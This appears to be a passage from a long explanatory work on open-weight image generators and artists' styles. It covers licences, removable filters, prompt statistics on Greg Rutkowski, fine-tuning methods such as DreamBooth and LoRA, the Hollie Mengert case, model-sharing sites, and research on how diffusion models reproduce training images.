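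Even a clear ban on imitating living artists would have been very hard to enforce against individuals. The licensor would first have to learn about the breach, but it would receive no usage data from a program running on a home computer. If the user published the picture, the licensor would still have to show that it came from this model, find out who made it, and sue. All this work would address only one picture, and the licensor would have no way to take the model back from the user.

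The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, but the licensor can do neither when the model runs without an internet connection. Its terms also include a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. People who kept version 1 because they preferred its pictures ignored this request without consequence.

The licence has more force against businesses, because a company that runs the model on a public website can be identified and has lawyers who read licences. The restrictions therefore probably had some effect on commercial services, which were also the easiest for artists to find and complain about.

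### The filter and the watermark

The sample code came with two safeguards. A safety checker examined each generated picture for sexual content, and if it found any, the program replaced the picture with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley. The program then added an invisible watermark, the text "StableDiffusionV1", so that software could later recognise the picture as machine-made.

Both ran as separate steps after the model had generated an image, so users could delete them or leave them out of their own interfaces. Stability AI presented this flexibility as a feature and noted that users could "readily" adjust the checker's settings.

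The checker would not have helped artists, because it looked for sexual images and would have passed a landscape in a living painter's style. A list of blocked artists' names would have been as easy to delete as the checker.

### Which artists people named

The best figures on artists' names come from McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*. They compared three sets of prompts, using language software to pick out people's names:

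| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Users | Most-named artist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion bot, August 2022 | 1,528,513 | 10,173 | Greg Rutkowski | 9.58% |
| Midjourney, June or July 2022 | 145,080 | 1,681 | Craig Mullins | 4.10% |
| Midjourney, October–November 2023 | 936,589 | 34,429 | Wes Anderson | 0.51% |

Rutkowski's 9.58% is a share of the prompts that named a person, not of all prompts. The people named included politicians and film stars as well as artists. McCormack and colleagues do not report how many prompts named anyone, so Rutkowski's share of all prompts is unknown, though it was lower than 9.58%. They also do not state what the percentages for the two Midjourney samples are shares of. These are probably also shares of the prompts that named a person, but if they are shares of all prompts, the fall from 9.58% to 0.51% looks larger than it was.

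The dates need some sorting out as well. McCormack and colleagues' text has the Stable Diffusion prompts collected over two weeks in August 2022, while their table gives 6 to 20 October. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, explain that people wrote the prompts in August and that the researchers downloaded them between 18 and 24 October. (The older Midjourney sample has a similar problem, with June in the text and July in the table.)

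The August date matters because the prompts came from the Discord bot, which early users had before the public release. The 9.58% figure therefore describes a hosted and moderated service. Rutkowski was already by far the most popular artist among its users before most people could download the weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that these users were mainly enthusiasts with experience of other image generators, so beginners may have written quite different prompts.

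#### Why one name was so common

Early users treated prompts rather like recipes and copied whatever seemed to work. "Highly detailed" was the most common phrase in the Stable Diffusion sample, at 11.19%, and "trending on artstation" reached 8.39%. ArtStation is a portfolio site for game and film artists, and people added its name in the hope of getting more polished pictures. (McCormack and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all phrases, but the top ten would then make up 78% of everything people typed. They are more likely shares of prompts.)

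McCormack and colleagues attribute the ArtStation phrases to early Stable Diffusion guides that recommended them. By late 2023 the phrases had dropped out of the top ten, as newer models made good pictures without them. Rutkowski's name may have spread and faded in the same way. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had included his name in an example prompt, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022).

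He was much less dominant on Midjourney. He did not make the top ten in the mid-2022 sample, where the tenth artist had a share of 0.80%, although MIT Technology Review found his name thousands of times on Midjourney's server. The two services had different users and habits, so comparing Stable Diffusion in 2022 with Midjourney in 2023 mixes a change over time with a difference between services. The two Midjourney samples make a fairer comparison, and between them the top artist's share fell by a factor of eight, if both percentages measure the same thing.

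People may have spread their requests over more names rather than stopped imitating artists. The 2023 list includes film directors, a sculptor and an architect, and McCormack and colleagues think this reflects a larger and more varied group of users.

The small percentages are also unreliable, because a single user can have a large effect on them. The architect Anne Holtrop was in the top ten with 0.23%, or at most about 2,150 prompts. The most active user in the 2023 sample wrote 3,666 prompts, so one enthusiast could have put him there. No user of the Stable Diffusion bot wrote more than 5,630 prompts, so it is very unlikely that only a few people produced Rutkowski's share.

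### Rutkowski's experience

Rutkowski, who is Polish, has worked on *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci had each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer.

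The 93,000 prompts are less than 1% of Lexica's collection, compared with 9.58% in the other count. Much of the gap must arise because Lexica's total includes prompts that name nobody, but this can't easily explain all of it. If the two sources had similar prompts, only about one in ten of Lexica's would name a person, which seems low given how fond users were of artists' names. Lexica may have counted differently, or its collection may have had a different mix of users. He is the most popular artist by a wide margin in both counts, though neither includes prompts that people typed at home and didn't share.

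Rutkowski was surprised at first and thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece he had worked on was out yet, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he asked MIT Technology Review. He expected that people would soon be unable to find his real work. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* also describes falsely credited images making his own hard to find in searches.

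Imitations probably appeared in searches for Greg Rutkowski's name because people often posted generated pictures together with their prompts. A search engine that found his name next to a picture of a dragon would be likely to treat the picture as his, even if the poster had not meant to deceive anyone. The evidence that this happened comes from Rutkowski's own account and press reports, which do not include a count of how many search results were imitations.

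The English descriptions he added to his pictures online, which help blind people and search engines, may have made his style easier to imitate by name. MIT Technology Review lists them among the reasons for his popularity in prompts. They can't be the whole explanation, since his name was rare in the captions that Baio and Willison searched, but artists who left their pictures without descriptions were probably harder to imitate this way.

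He complained to Hyperallergic about the developers, who had used artists' works and names without asking. He did not blame the people who used his name, and thought that for them it was "a cool experiment".

### Later open-weight models

Stability AI continued to publish weights, and other companies joined it. These are some of the main releases since 2022:

| Model | Developer | Release | Licence for the weights |
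|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL 1.0 | Stability AI | July 2023 | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |
| FLUX.1 | Black Forest Labs | August 2024 | Apache 2.0 (schnell); non-commercial (dev) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI | October 2024 | Stability AI Community License |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 | Black Forest Labs | from November 2025 | non-commercial (dev); Apache 2.0 (smallest klein version) |

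Rombach, Esser and Andreas Blattmann, who worked on the original Stable Diffusion, left Stability AI and founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models. The company keeps its strongest models, called "pro", on its own servers and publishes the weights of the others.

Licences have moved away from the approach of 2022. SDXL's licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, still required every derived model to carry at least the same restrictions on use. Stability AI's Community License (2024) added a requirement that businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue arrange a paid licence. Black Forest Labs' licence for its dev models also requires payment for commercial use of the model. Qwen-Image is released under Apache 2.0, an ordinary software licence with no restrictions on use, so making a likeness of a politician with it does not breach the licence, though it may be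 illegal.

Licences have therefore moved towards protecting developers' income more, or towards having fewer conditions of any kind, but not towards forbidding imitation. Some of the newer models do respond less to artists' names, as the tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev described earlier found, but this comes from how the developers trained them and could not have come from a licence.

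The models have also become much larger. Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters in its denoiser alone, which take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for nearly all home graphics cards, so home users run compressed versions or smaller models, such as the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2. Many people still use older models. CompVis's page for the first Stable Diffusion checkpoint recently showed about 69,000 downloads in a month.

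### How much of the spread came from open weights

People were already naming artists in prompts before Stable Diffusion's weights were released publicly. Rutkowski's name appeared in the example prompt for Disco Diffusion, in thousands of Midjourney prompts and in a large share of those on the Stable Diffusion bot. The companies that kept their weights private had also trained on artists' pictures without asking. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, admitted that artists had no way to opt out of its training data, as 80 Level's *Midjourney founder on the tool's goal* reports.

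The closed services were large as well. In the summer of 2022, Holz said Midjourney was producing millions of images a day, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO in 10 years Xbox AI will dream your video game*. In September, DALL-E had 1.5 million users making more than 2 million images a day (OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022)), and by 3 November both figures had doubled (OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022)). By August 2025, Midjourney had more than 20 million users (TIME, 2025). These totals cover all images, and nobody knows how many imitated an artist. But there would almost certainly have been a great deal of style mimicry even if Stable Diffusion had stayed on Stability AI's servers.

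Stable Diffusion may have pushed its competitors to widen access faster. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks after the release, but the timing is only weak evidence of pressure. OpenAI credited better safety filters, and it had been admitting hundreds of thousands of people since July.

The amount of imitation on home computers is unknown, and it could be large. McCormack and colleagues point out that once people could download Stable Diffusion, their prompts no longer passed through Discord, where researchers could collect them. Most of the numbers therefore come from the better-documented services, which may make those services look more important than they were. However, imitations can push an artist's work down in search results only if people publish them, and Midjourney published its users' pictures by default.

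The release most changed what could happen after an artist objected. A company can block an artist's name on its own service, as some later did, but people who have downloaded the weights can decide for themselves whether to use it. This matters most for artists whose names had little effect on the original model's output, and for those who ask developers to leave out their work, because a user with the weights can add a style that the developer never included or has since removed. Rutkowski was among the artists who asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Another user then built an image generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

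## How a few images can teach a model a new style

Personalisation, which means training a finished model a little further, can add a style from far fewer pictures than the roughly 200 that Verma and colleagues estimated for the original training. Among the main methods, textual inversion adds one word vector, DreamBooth retrains the whole denoiser, and LoRA trains a small file of corrections.

### Textual inversion

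A model may be able to draw things that nobody can describe to it. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) addressed this by inventing a word, S*, and searching for the vector that gives it the right meaning.

Textual inversion gives S* a starting vector of its own, v, like the 768-number vectors that Stable Diffusion 1 has for its ordinary tokens. Training works as before, on a set of usually three to five of the user's pictures with captions such as "A painting in the style of S*", but it adjusts only v. The text encoder and the denoiser stay fixed:

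v* = arg min_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here c(v) is the encoded caption containing S*, and "arg min" means the value of v that makes the average error smallest.

If someone uses five of Ilse Marren's harbour pictures, the search moves the vector v towards values that make the existing denoiser produce knife marks, high horizons and black-green shadows. The user can then ask for a tram in the style of S*. In Stable Diffusion 1, the vector would be about 3 kilobytes. Gal and colleagues used an earlier latent diffusion model and needed about two hours per concept.

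Gal and colleagues found that pictures made with a single learned vector were typically more faithful to an object than pictures made from either a short or a long written description. They had paid people to describe the objects in up to 12 words or up to 30, well enough for an artist to recreate them. However, vectors that reproduced an object more closely were harder to combine with new instructions.

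There is less evidence for styles. The paper's scores come from prompts such as "A photo of S*", while its style results are sample pictures based on the work of two online artists, QinniArt and David Revoy. For most pictures in that part of the paper, the researchers generated 16 candidates and chose the best. They also found that the method had trouble with precise shapes, though they thought this often mattered little for art.

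Gal and colleagues warned that a user could train on an artist's images without consent instead of paying the artist for work, and that such copying might become hard to detect or pursue in court. They hoped that artists would benefit too, for example by licensing their styles.

### DreamBooth

Textual inversion can only find what the denoiser can already draw. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) got around this limit by retraining the whole denoiser, which has 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.

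Ruiz and colleagues gave every picture of a particular dog, for example, the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier that the model has no strong associations with. An ordinary word such as "special" works poorly because training first has to undo its existing meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is not much better, since the software may split it into single letters, which are all common. They therefore picked rare tokens from the model's vocabulary. The word "dog" stays in the caption so that the model can use what it has already learned about dogs.

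Retraining everything on a handful of pictures causes two problems. The model may gradually forget what other dogs look like, so that "a dog" also produces the user's dog. The pictures may also become less varied and repeat the poses in the training set. To prevent this, the original model first generates up to about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog", and the program trains on these alongside the user's pictures. In the notation used above, the objective is

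L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, c_pr)‖² ]

The first term is the error on the user's pictures, with the identifier in the caption c. The second, the prior-preservation loss, is the error on the generated pictures z′, with their own noise ε′ and step t′ and the plain caption c_pr. The number λ sets how much the second term counts, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1. (They write both errors in terms of the clean image instead of the noise, which is equivalent if one weights the steps suitably.)

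Suppose the two errors are 0.10 and 0.02, for a total of 0.12. A change to the weights that lowers the first to 0.07 but raises the second to 0.07 increases the total to 0.14, so training tends to avoid it. For a style, the generic caption could be "a painting". Without the second error in the total, a model trained on Marren's harbours might put knife marks on every painting it makes.

The extra term worked fairly well. Ruiz and colleagues measured how closely supposedly random members of a class resembled the user's own subject, and adding the term lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.49 (lower is better). Accuracy in the subject itself fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68.

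In a comparison of DreamBooth with textual inversion, 72 people judged which of two pictures better matched a reference object. They chose DreamBooth 68% of the time and textual inversion 22%, and were undecided on the rest. DreamBooth also won on following the prompt, by 81% to 12%. The test covered 30 objects and pets but no styles. The gap may be smaller for styles, because a style only has to look right overall, while copying a particular object requires exact details, such as the numeral on a clock.

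Google, where most of the researchers worked, announced DreamBooth on 26 August, four days after the release of Stable Diffusion's weights, but did not release the code. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) reports that an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later. Others soon made it faster and reduced the memory it needed.

### LoRA

DreamBooth produces a complete new copy of the model for every style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from research on language models, avoids this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wanted to adapt GPT-3 to many tasks without storing another 350 gigabytes for each one. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

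The weights of a layer form a matrix W₀, which is a table of numbers with d rows and k columns. Full retraining can change every entry. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is called the rank, and the user keeps it small. The loss is the same as before, but training minimises it only over A and B:

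min over A, B of E‖ε − ε_(W₀+BA)(z_t, t, c)‖²

A 768 × 768 matrix, a size that occurs in Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder, has 589,824 parameters. At rank 4, B (768 × 4) and A (4 × 768) have 3,072 parameters each, so the add-on has 6,144, or about 1% as many. The product BA is also 768 × 768, so it can change every entry of W₀, but not independently, because every row of BA is a mixture of A's four rows.

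Only testing can show whether such a restricted change is enough. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was sufficient for GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks of up to 12,288. On several language tasks, LoRA did about as well as full retraining or better. They did not test image models.

At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the user can choose how strongly to apply the add-on by multiplying BA by a number, usually between 0 and 1. If an original weight is 0.30 and the add-on would add 0.04 to it, half strength gives 0.32. Users can also add several LoRAs together, for instance one for a style and one for a character. But a LoRA fits only the model it was made for and that model's close relatives, because the matrix shapes must match and the corrections were learned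 for particular weights.

The programmer Simo Ryu, known online as cloneofsimo, was the first to train LoRAs for Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*. His project's description, reproduced in *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, says that training is twice as fast as with DreamBooth and produces "insanely small" files of 1 to 6 megabytes. It also says that LoRA sometimes works better than full retraining, but leaves a thorough comparison to future work.

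People often combine LoRA with DreamBooth. The two fit together easily because LoRA determines which numbers to train, while DreamBooth supplies the identifier and the generic pictures. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues collected LoRA's many variants in a software library called LyCORIS.

### Why styles became cheap to make and share

Most of LoRA's practical advantage over DreamBooth is in the size of the file:

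| Method | Parameters trained in Stable Diffusion 1 | File to share | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 768 | about 3 kilobytes | about 2 hours |
| DreamBooth | 860 million | several gigabytes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| LoRA | up to a few million | 1 to 6 megabytes | from 8 minutes |

The times were measured on different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. Gal and colleagues reported the two hours and Ruiz and colleagues the five minutes, on a data-centre graphics processor. The other two figures come from *Introducing LoRA*, a blog post by Replicate, which sold this kind of training. LoRA files are smaller than the 1% in the example suggests because people generally add corrections only to the model's attention layers.

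A hundred complete copies of Stable Diffusion 1 would fill about 420 gigabytes. A hundred LoRAs of 5 megabytes each, plus one copy of the model, need less than 5 gigabytes. A website can therefore store a great many LoRAs for little money, and a visitor can download one in a few seconds and try it.

Training became just as accessible. By February 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had published LoRA training scripts. According to Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2023), 5 or 10 images of a subject are usually enough. Hugging Face said training required 11 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card had.

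Someone without such a card could rent one. Baio took 20 minutes and paid about 40 cents to train a DreamBooth model on 30 photographs of himself. Stable Diffusion had not been able to produce his face before. Having little or no work in LAION's data therefore no longer protected artists much, since someone could train a model on ten good scans from a painter's portfolio site.

### Supplying a picture instead of training

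All of these methods require a training run for each new style. Gal and colleagues suggested avoiding this by training an encoder once to turn anyone's pictures directly into something the model can use. Several groups have since built such systems. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes one, FastComposer, which uses an image encoder to put new subjects in a picture without further training.

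IP-Adapter, which researchers at Tencent published in 2023, is a well-known method of this kind. An image encoder turns the reference picture into a few vectors, much as the text encoder does with the prompt. Next to each cross-attention layer for the text there is a second one for these vectors, and the model adds the two results:

output = Attention(Q, K, V) + m · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

K and V come from the prompt, K′ and V′ come from the reference picture, and m controls how strongly the picture influences the output. The developers trained the new layers once and left the original denoiser unchanged, so the user only has to supply a picture and doesn't need to train anything.

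This approach is limited because the generator receives only the encoder's summary of the reference picture. DALL-E 2 could also take a picture as input, and Gal and colleagues tried it on several objects. It did well with familiar ones such as Aladdin's lamp, but lost the distinctive details of an unusual mug and teapot, which were probably absent from the encoder's training data. Styles would probably lose detail in a similar way. An encoder might summarise Marren's ferry as a dark, thickly painted harbour and leave out whatever distinguishes her from other painters of dark harbours.

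In-context editing models keep more of the reference picture. Black Forest Labs released one, FLUX.1 Kontext, in 2025. Its denoiser is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The program encodes the reference picture to a latent and adds its patches to those of the new, still noisy picture. At every step, each new patch can draw on every patch of the reference. Black Forest Labs trained the model on pairs of pictures linked by an instruction, so a user can provide a painting and ask for a tram in the same style.

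Like the style transfer of 2015, this can work from a single painting, but a single painting is ambiguous. Marren's ferry alone doesn't show whether the three gulls belong to her style or just to that picture. Several references make this easier to determine, and recent models accept them. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces updates from the model-sharing site Civitai, lists FLUX 3 Image as accepting up to 10 reference pictures and Krea 3 up to six.

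Reference pictures also work on hosted services, so a user no longer needs the weights to imitate an artist whose work was not in the model's training data. The prompt does not have to include the artist's name, which makes a list of blocked names much less useful. However, the company running the service receives the reference picture and could check it.

In late 2026 people use both reference pictures and LoRAs. Supplying a reference is probably easier for making a single picture. LoRAs are still common for repeated use, perhaps because a LoRA can draw on dozens of pictures and other people can use it as a ready-made file. Civitai has kept adding LoRA training for new models, such as MiniMax H3 Image in November, even though that model also accepts reference pictures. LoRA files have grown along with the models, and Hugging Face's more recent guide, *LoRA*, gives a size of a few hundred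 megabytes.

### Hollie Mengert

In autumn 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, got an email with a link to a Reddit discussion. A user called MysteryInc152 had used DreamBooth to retrain Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and had released the model, hollie-mengert-artstyle, for anyone to use. Including the phrase "holliemengert artstyle" in a prompt produced the style. Baio interviewed both of them.

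MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in Canada. He wanted to make comic books, which would have taken him years on his own even if he could draw, and Stable Diffusion was poor at keeping a consistent 2D style. He had not known Mengert's work before. Another Reddit user had been trying to train a model on it, with disappointing results, and Kalu helped by choosing better pictures. The training took about 2.5 hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than $2.

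Mengert told Baio that "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool". Nobody had asked her permission, and she would have refused. She couldn't have agreed to the use of all the pictures, because many belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, and she posted those only with the client's permission. She suspected that Kalu had thought of her as a brand rather than a person who had spent years developing her work.

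She also did not think the model imitated her well. It had picked up brush textures, rendering and some colours and shapes, which she called the most superficial part of art. In her view, illustrators get hired for appealing and relatable characters, and she didn't think the model's characters reflected the decisions she would make. This made the use of her name worse, since it was attached to pictures that she felt did not represent her.

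Mengert is the best judge of what is missing, but she is also an interested party, and some people on Reddit thought the imitation was nearly exact. Both may be right, because texture and colour are much the same in all 32 pictures and a model can learn them easily. The reason a character stands or smiles in a certain way changes from one picture to the next, and 32 examples may be too few to learn it from. A client who mainly wants the general look might not notice the difference, so Mengert could lose work to the model even if her criticism of its quality is right.

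Kalu thought that training and sharing the model was legal. He said that a style can't be copyrighted, and he expected courts to find the training to be fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying. He argued that Stable Diffusion could not be storing its training images, because it had been trained on over 100 terabytes of them but took up only 4 gigabytes, and he compared generation to recalling a vivid memory. He also considered the technology inevitable, with Adobe and Microsoft already adding it to their products.

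On Reddit he had gone further, arguing that there was "no functional difference" between using Stable Diffusion as released and training it on one artist. He had a point about consent, since the original model was also trained on the work of many living artists who had not been asked. But the functional difference was large. Someone had retrained a model on Mengert's work, presumably because the original could not imitate her well, and after Kalu's release anyone could imitate her by typing two words.

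Kalu was less certain when Baio asked whether an artist should have any say. He conceded that the case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". But he returned to his view that artists would probably have no say if the use was transformative, meaning that it made something new out of the originals.

The next day he asked Baio how Mengert had reacted. When he heard, he said her reaction was fair enough, and explained that he had used her name because he did not want to hide whose work the model was based on. Two minutes later he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. He said he could no longer change the prompt word, because the model had been trained with it. Two days after that, he released a model trained on 40 images by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

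DreamBooth works with any rare identifier, so the model could have been trained without her name. Using her name gave her credit but also tied her to pictures she hadn't made, and leaving it out would have made the copying harder to discover. Renaming the file solved only part of the problem, because the model could imitate her pictures as well as before.

### Rutkowski's style returns

In 2023, a user built a LoRA to bring back Greg Rutkowski's style, and people have since done the same for newer models. *The mysterious science of LoRA training (sdxl)*, a feed of posts from Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum, includes a post linking to a LoRA on Civitai for his style in the model Anima. The post credits the LoRA to Circlestone Labs, which it describes as Anima's maker. If that is correct, a developer has offered a living artist's style as an optional add-on for its own model.

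### The sites where people share styles

Civitai opened in November 2022 and is one of the largest sites for sharing add-ons and retrained models. Hugging Face also hosts them, along with other kinds of AI models, and LibLib is a popular Chinese site. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a paper on how attackers could tamper with LoRAs, reports that people train 868,069 a month on Civitai, or about 20 a minute. The figure comes from Runpod, a company that rents out graphics processors, and covers LoRAs of every kind. Many are probably experiments that their makers never publish. The most popular LoRAs on these sites have hundreds of thousands of downloads, and some have millions.

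Artists' styles are only part of what people share. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) analyzed Civitai and found that the most common subject tags included "celebrity", "game" and "cartoon". Some style LoRAs are not meant to imitate any one artist. *Stylebreeder* (2024), which studied the styles that users of image generators create, offered 100 LoRAs for download, though the paper notes that some generated styles closely resemble those of existing artists who get no credit.

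There are good reasons to make LoRAs that don't involve copying a living artist. CTPwiki's *LoRA* gives the examples of a particular genre of manga, the look of film noir, hands and legible text, all of which general-purpose models may handle badly. An illustrator could also train one on her own drawings and keep it private.

Making LoRAs can now be paid work. In November 2026 Civitai introduced a service that lets users commission a LoRA from another member. The site holds the payment, in its own currency, until the customer accepts the result. Creators can also charge for access to their models.

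The sites' rules protect the people who make models better than the people whose pictures go into them. Since October 2026 Civitai has refused files already published in another creator's model, and it removes any copies its scans find. This protects the maker of a Marren LoRA from someone who uploads the same file, but it doesn't protect Marren. In the same month Civitai began asking people who train on the MiniMax H3 model to confirm, before first publishing the result, that they had the right to train and share it. The updates from early October to 20 November added no rule specifically about living artists' styles, and the Rutkowski LoRA suggests that Civitai has allowed a model to carry a living artist's name.

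In at least one case, Hugging Face relied on copyright complaints to handle an artist's objection to a model. In *Copyright infringement*, a user called Bwant reported that someone had trained a model on their artwork to harass them. A staff member invited the uploader to respond and asked Bwant for a formal takedown notice under American copyright law in case the two could not agree. The uploader offered to remove the model if it infringed copyright. Artists in this position have to make a legal claim that their pictures were copied, because a complaint that the model imitates their style may not be enough.

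Some commercial training services have stricter written rules. Scenario's *Datasets with Copyright Protected or Licensed Materials* requires users to have legal permission for any image they do not own, and warns that they may lose their accounts if they use licensed material. But a service can't easily tell who owns an uploaded drawing, and someone training a model at home does not have to accept its terms.

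An artist also has to find the model before she can complain. *What Lurks Within?* found that many of the words that activate LoRAs on Civitai are not English words, so searching for her name may turn up nothing. Civitai lets people publish their training pictures with the model, which would help, but doesn't require it. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) suggests analysing the style directly from a LoRA's weights, which may help to find unauthorised models. The researchers had tested this method on LoRAs they trained themselves, but not yet on ones from Civitai.

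Even a successful complaint removes only the copy on that site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned models of real people in 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that people then uploaded some of the deleted files to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A style LoRA is just as easy to save and upload again.

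## How generators reproduce people, characters and particular pictures

Many shared LoRAs are made for drawing one actor or cartoon character, and viewers judge a likeness more strictly than a style. Many different pictures of a tram could pass as the style of Ilse Marren, but the fox in her children's books always has the same snout and yellow raincoat, and a child will notice if either is wrong. Faces leave even less room for error because people are very good at telling them apart, so setting the eyes slightly too close together makes a portrait look like someone else.

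Verma and colleagues' thresholds fit this, since every model they tested needed more images for celebrities than for artists, although they scored faces and styles with different networks. But with clear pictures, a fixed target can make training easier. Twenty photographs of an actor all show the same face, while twenty of Marren's harbour pictures share only some features. The model has also learned from its original training how faces vary, so it only has to learn which face this is.

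A single existing picture is the narrowest target of all. Two groups of researchers tested how often Stable Diffusion reproduces one.

### Searching for copied parts

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues looked for copied objects as well as copied pictures. They counted an object in the foreground or background as copied if it also appeared in a training image, identical except for minor changes such as flipping or cropping. They excluded style because they considered it too subjective.

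Copy-detection software usually turns each image into a vector and compares the vectors. This can fail when a generated street scene contains a car from one training photograph and a tree from another, because the whole image may resemble neither. Somepalli and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on ten image collections. They built half of the collections themselves, for example by pasting part of one photograph into another, so they knew what the software should find.

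They then trained small models on photographs of celebrities. A model trained on only 300 photographs copied them constantly, and one trained on 3,000 did so occasionally. A model trained on the full set of about 30,000 produced similar faces but no exact copies among the closest matches. They also found no significant copying in a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. Taken alone, these results would suggest that copying disappears when there is enough data.

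Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on far more data but still copied. Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from the 12 million images that Baio and Willison had made searchable. They generated a picture from each caption and searched the 12 million images for its closest match. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these contained obvious copies. Oddly, none of the generated pictures matched the image its caption came from.

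The true rate of copying may be higher or lower than 1.88%. Not every picture that scored above 0.5 contained a copy, which would make the rate lower. But the researchers searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they probably missed many copies. Captions from the training data may trigger copying more often than the prompts people normally write.

Some phrases were especially likely to trigger copying. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the pictures contained the same sofa, probably because a shop had advertised many different prints with the same photograph of a sofa underneath.

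### Extracting whole pictures

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter definition. They counted a generated picture as a copy only if nearly all of it matched a training image, which they measured by

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here a and b are the two images, aᵢ and bᵢ are their values at position i on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The limit for a copy was 0.15.

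Comparing millions of generated pictures with the whole training set would have taken too long, so the researchers first looked for likely copies. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. A program flagged groups of at least 10 almost identical pictures from the same caption, since pictures that matched despite different random starts were probably memorised. Plain grey backgrounds caused false alarms, so the program divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by their worst-matching pair of tiles.

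Of the flagged pictures, 94 were copies by the distance measure, and the researchers identified 13 more by eye. The paper gives a total of 109, although these figures add up to 107. The copies came from about 0.03% of the captions the researchers tried, and they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the copies, a product for sale in 17%, and a logo or poster in 14%. The remaining tenth or so were other art and graphics.

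Imagen, a Google model that the public could not download, was more prone to copying than Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues prompted it with the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and recovered 23 of the images. They call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is unfair because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list, to images with fewer duplicates. A second, more convincing test used training images that were unlike anything else in the data. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 tried, each of which had occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater size and its longer training on a smaller dataset.

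### Why duplicates matter

A picture that appears hundreds of times in training has much more influence on the weights than one that appears once. Most of the images Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, though they had deliberately searched among duplicated images.

Somepalli and colleagues' random captions give a better comparison. A typical image in their collection occurred 11.6 times, while images that closely matched a generated picture (a score above 0.5) occurred 34.1 times on average. When they included weaker matches too, a typical match occurred 3.1 times. Duplication therefore seems to matter for copying but not for looser resemblance.

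Duplication can't be the whole cause of copying, because Somepalli and colleagues' small models copied photographs that probably had no duplicates. They also point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times wouldn't change the resulting model if training took the same number of steps. Copying depends on how often training returns to a particular picture. Training returns often to every picture in a small collection, but only to the duplicates in a large one.

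Removing duplicates should therefore reduce copying. Nasr and colleagues tested this on models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. They found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million generated pictures. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining, they found 986, or 23% fewer. They expected a larger benefit for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on duplication.

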